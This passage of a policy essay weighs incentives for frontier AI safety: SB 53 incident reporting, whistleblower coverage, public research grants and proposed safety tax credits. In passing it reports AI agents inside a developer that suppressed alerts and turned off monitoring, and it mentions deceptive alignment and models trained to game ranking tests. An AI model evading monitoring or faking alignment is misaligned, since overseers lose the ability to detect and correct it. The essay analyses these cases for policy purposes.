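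Companies that report incidents openly could quickly be put at a disadvantage if regulators or customers judged them by the number they reported. A developer that reports 80 failures may have better monitoring than a rival that reports none, so any subsidy or penalty based on incident counts would reward companies for not looking for failures. It would be safer to penalize concealment and to pay for monitoring that an outsider can test, for example by secretly staging an AI model's escape attempt and seeing whether the company notices.

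The public will learn less about AI incidents than the regulator does. The California Legislature exempted incident reports under SB 53 from the state's public records law, and the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports that the state will publish only anonymous, combined figures, starting in 2027. A detailed public report might show attackers how to repeat an incident, but secrecy also prevents customers and investors from using the reports to reward more careful companies. In October, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. If OpenAI reported this to the state as deception by a model, the public could not see the report.

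Employees can see safety effort that documents and incident reports do not reveal, but SB 53 protects only some of those who report problems. Luskin points out that the law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and leaves out contractors, outside auditors and most other staff. An engineer who knows that colleagues rushed a test might not qualify. Extending the protection would cost the government almost nothing and would give developers a reason to take care even where inspectors cannot look.

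Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They argue that regulating too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Disclosure helps because companies have most of the expertise. But the argument depends on the state receiving the right information, and Ziosi and colleagues say that California still has to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

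In August 2026, OpenAI proposed expanding SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to protect against models' attempts to get around internal controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes this as a reversal by a company that had opposed the law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) is more cautious, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to the governor warned about fragmented state rules without naming SB 53.

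OpenAI's request fits the race models, in which a developer may welcome a requirement that also binds its rivals. If OpenAI has already paid for the monitoring, the rule would also raise only its competitors' costs, though neither motive makes the rule a bad one.

### Public money for people outside the companies

The clearest examples of public money for AI safety come from the UK. In July 2025, the government's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. The institute had earlier set aside £8.5 million for grants to study how society can withstand AI risks.

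These grants pay outside researchers and do not lower the cost of a frontier developer's own safety work. Anthropic was one of the project's backers, not a recipient. The grants are also small compared with what developers spend. The £15 million (about $20 million) is less than half a percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026.

California plans to provide computing power instead of cash. SB 53 set up a group of experts and officials to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. If most of its users are universities, it will add to safety knowledge without subsidizing developers' own safety effort. Large developers would have little use for it because they own or rent far more computing power than a state is likely to buy.

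Outside research can still change what developers do. A better method for detecting deception makes it cheaper for every company to look for deception, including where no regulator can check. In the toy model, this would lower the cost of hidden effort. But developers must still choose to use the method, and they might cut research that they expect outsiders to do for them. Funding for outside research is therefore best suited to producing knowledge that many companies can use, but developers still need a reason to act on it.

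Direct payments to developers remain mostly proposals. In 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress for a 25 percent tax credit for AI security research (Axios, *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation*, 2025), but Congress did not include it in the tax law it passed that July. US tax law supports research in general, but it doesn't distinguish between making a model safer and making it more capable. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper compute for any purpose can make a disaster more likely, so such general support may do harm if capable systems are hard to make safe.

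Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a more recent bill that would take money from AI companies instead of giving it to them. It followed a proposal by legal scholars for an "equity tax" that would give the public part-ownership of the largest firms (LPE Project, *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*). This would not reward safety effort directly, though it might slow the race by reducing the private prize for winning, as a smaller prize does in Gan's simulation. But it would also give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates.

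### A tax credit that the government can take back

The most developed proposal for paying developers comes from Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026). They estimate that AI companies spend tens or hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to recover tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so a country that fears falling behind China could adopt them.

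*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives a shorter version of the case for a safety credit. Arbel compares the credit to the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for research on rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, he writes, but the act changed where they spent the next dollar. He thinks a safety credit could similarly influence how a research director uses a new team or a new set of chips.

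A tax credit for a quarter of the cost of safety research, like the one the US offers for testing rare-disease drugs, would make some projects worthwhile that were not before, even for a rich company. But a drug company profits from its research only if regulators agree that the drug works, and the Orphan Drug Act also gives it seven years without competition on the approved drug. Safety research has no equivalent of drug approval, so a government would have to pay for the research without knowing whether it helped.

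The plan to recover the money partly addresses this problem. According to a TaxProf Blog review of an earlier draft, a developer would have to repay its credits if its systems later caused a significant safety failure. It could also face a tax surcharge for preventable risks, such as releasing a system that foreseeably harms critical infrastructure. The threat of repayment encourages safety effort that regulators cannot see, because shallow testing makes a failure more likely even if the paperwork is perfect.

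Repayment works like liability capped at the size of the credit, so the incentive it creates could be weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has received $100 million in credits and that more careful testing would lower its chance of a significant failure from 5 to 3 percent. The testing would save the developer $2 million in expected repayments, so it would not spend more than that on testing to avoid repayment. If the failure would do $10 billion of harm, the same testing is worth $200 million to society.

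The threat also applies only to companies that claim the credit. A developer that expects trouble might decline it, which would leave the riskiest company with the weakest incentive. The surcharge applies to everyone, but it is a penalty, so it would meet the political opposition that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel hope to avoid with a credit. Both measures also depend on the government finding out about failures, which gives companies another reason to keep quiet about events like the German wiki incident.

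### Paying for new labels or for work already planned

Arbel acknowledges that the most serious objection to subsidizing safety research is the difficulty of telling it from ordinary development. He notes that scores on many safety benchmarks improve whenever a model becomes more capable. His main reply is that companies already have enough incentive to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially since being caught would damage their reputation. He adds that the proposal in the longer article includes checks by auditors.

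The reply deals with only one kind of abuse. A company can also profit from the credit without diverting any money, if it carries on with the same research, describes some of it as safety work and collects a quarter of that work's cost. This requires only a change in the accounts. The Chinese companies that relabelled about a quarter of their reported research also had strong commercial reasons to do research. Reputation is a weak safeguard too when much of the research serves both purposes, because the company can defend the label honestly.

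Companies might also claim the credit for real safety research they had already planned. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) would try to prevent this by requiring a company to spend more than it did the year before. Companies would also have to publish their findings and keep a public safety policy up to date.

The previous year's spending is a poor baseline for a tax credit in an industry growing this fast. Anthropic's spending on computing roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. If safety research kept a constant share of that spending, three quarters of the safety spending would count as new. With a 5 percent share, a credit on the increase would have paid the company about $52 million for the second quarter of 2026 without changing its behavior.

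The baseline also weakens the incentive to do more safety research. An extra dollar of research earns 25 cents this year but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. At a 10 percent discount rate, the company gains only about 2 cents. A baseline linked to the company's total spending on computing would work better, because the company would earn the credit only by giving safety a larger share. The incentive to relabel would remain.

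If the credit instead covered all of a company's safety spending once it passed the baseline, the company would have a strong incentive to pass it, but also a strong temptation to relabel just enough other work as safety work to get there. China used this design. In either form, a company with no tax to pay would gain nothing from the credit unless the government paid it out in cash.

The requirement to publish has a clearer benefit, for the same reasons as in the AI Futures Project's proposal for a safety compute floor.

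### Rewards for buyers, patents and prestige

Arbel also proposes rewarding the customers of safe developers. A business might receive a tax credit worth 10 percent of what it spends on an AI service that has passed a safety certification. Foreign companies would have to meet the same standard for their American customers to get the credit. He compares this to tax advantages for energy-efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products for the American market.

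This would be a much stronger incentive than a research credit, but it would also cost much more. If all of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 had qualified, the credit would have cost about $1.6 billion for Anthropic alone. A 25 percent credit on safety research would have cost about $110 million over the same period if safety took 5 percent of the company's computing budget. Making AI services cheaper would also increase their use, so total harm could rise even if each use became a little safer.

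Certification is the harder part. Arbel wants it to cover properties such as whether a model resists "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals. Nobody can test for this reliably, so the scheme would be safer for properties that an independent team can test directly by attacking the system, such as security against theft.

His proposals for public purchasing would avoid some of this cost by giving developers with a good safety record priority for government contracts, quicker security clearances and access to government data. As with farm support, this would need little extra public money but would have less influence over the largest developers.

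He also suggests letting companies patent safety methods, with a legal duty to license them to everyone at a modest price. The inventor would then earn something when rivals used its work, at no cost to the taxpayer. But companies use most safety methods internally, so a patent owner may never find out that a rival is using its method.

Finally, Arbel proposes medals and public rankings for safety research. He cites an American workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50 percent below their industry's average. This is weak evidence that prestige makes companies safer, because safe companies are the most likely to apply and the programme selects companies with good records. He also argues that companies cannot easily fake prestige. That may be true of respect from other researchers, who can examine the work, but it is less true of a public ranking, because a developer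 can train a model for the tests that determine its rank.

Arbel presents these measures as useful while mandates are politically infeasible, and as preparation for later rules. Since he wrote in April 2026, California has signed two auditing laws and its government has proposed compulsory standards, so mandates now look more feasible, at least in some states. His point about preparation is still good, because a government cannot require tests that do not yet exist.

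### What developers did without being required to

OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power for work on controlling very advanced AI shows how hard it is to check a promise about inputs. Arbel writes that the company later left the team responsible with 1 to 2 percent.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which total it refers to. The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If its total doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for a later period, the promised amount would have been 5 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after two. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge, so a broken promise is the more likely explanation. But outsiders could not have confirmed this from the pledge alone, because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had or how much the team received. A rule requiring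 a share of computing power would need to define the total and provide access to the records.

Anthropic's promise to pause was different, since it concerned what the company would do in a dangerous situation. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Even if the promise had been part of the framework the law requires, the law would have allowed the change as long as Anthropic published its reasons. Anthropic said it could not hold back alone while competitors moved ahead. That is consistent with the race models, but a company that simply wanted to go faster would also have an interest in saying it.

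Diario TI reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI temporarily paused part of its work on frontier models and slowed some training while it improved containment and monitoring. In November, Anthropic delayed training by six weeks and transferred more than 100 employees. Both companies accepted some delay, so commercial incentives do not push only towards speed.

The order of events suggests that those incentives were too weak before anything went wrong. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The company apparently knew about a useful precaution and did not take it until an incident had made headlines. Bonta, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The company may instead have underestimated the danger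 and corrected its mistake when it learned more. OpenAI told Axios that its models had advanced faster than it expected. Better information would help more than a subsidy if ignorance was the main cause, but it would not be enough if the cause was competition.

Outsiders can see a six-week pause, but not how much the company improved its safeguards during it. Moving 100 people to safety work does not show what they do there, or whether some were already doing similar work under another title. Security projects protect a developer's own secrets as well as the public, so it would fund many of them for its own benefit. Evaluators working inside the companies could answer some of these questions, especially if they could compare plans from before an incident with what staff did afterwards.

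### Why the effect of the laws is still unknown

It is too early to tell whether any of these laws has made developers take more care. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, New York's law has not yet taken effect, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The United States has no safety tax credit to study. Researchers therefore have to use theory and evidence from other industries to infer how a subsidy or mandate affects frontier developers' safety effort.

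Simply comparing figures from before and after SB 53 took effect would be a misleading way to judge the law. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the average score on an index of how open AI developers are fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, before the law took effect. If the score rises in 2026, the cause could be the law, the incidents of that summer or a change in what the index measures. The number of AI incidents in one public database rose from 233 to 362 over the same period, which could mean that companies are less careful, that more people use AI or that outsiders have become better at noticing problems.

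SB 53 covers all the large developers that do business in California, so a comparison group would be hard to find. Smaller companies are exempt from its heaviest duties, but they differ too much from Anthropic or OpenAI to show what the large developers would have done without the law.

California could still learn a good deal by asking each developer to start recording now how many hours specialists spend on each test, how often a second team finds something the first missed, and how long the company takes to fix a problem. Auditors could verify a random sample of the records. If California later phased in compulsory audits, choosing at random which kinds of test to audit first, researchers could compare audited and unaudited tests within the same company. That comparison would not require many developers, although a company might move its best staff to the tests about to be audited.
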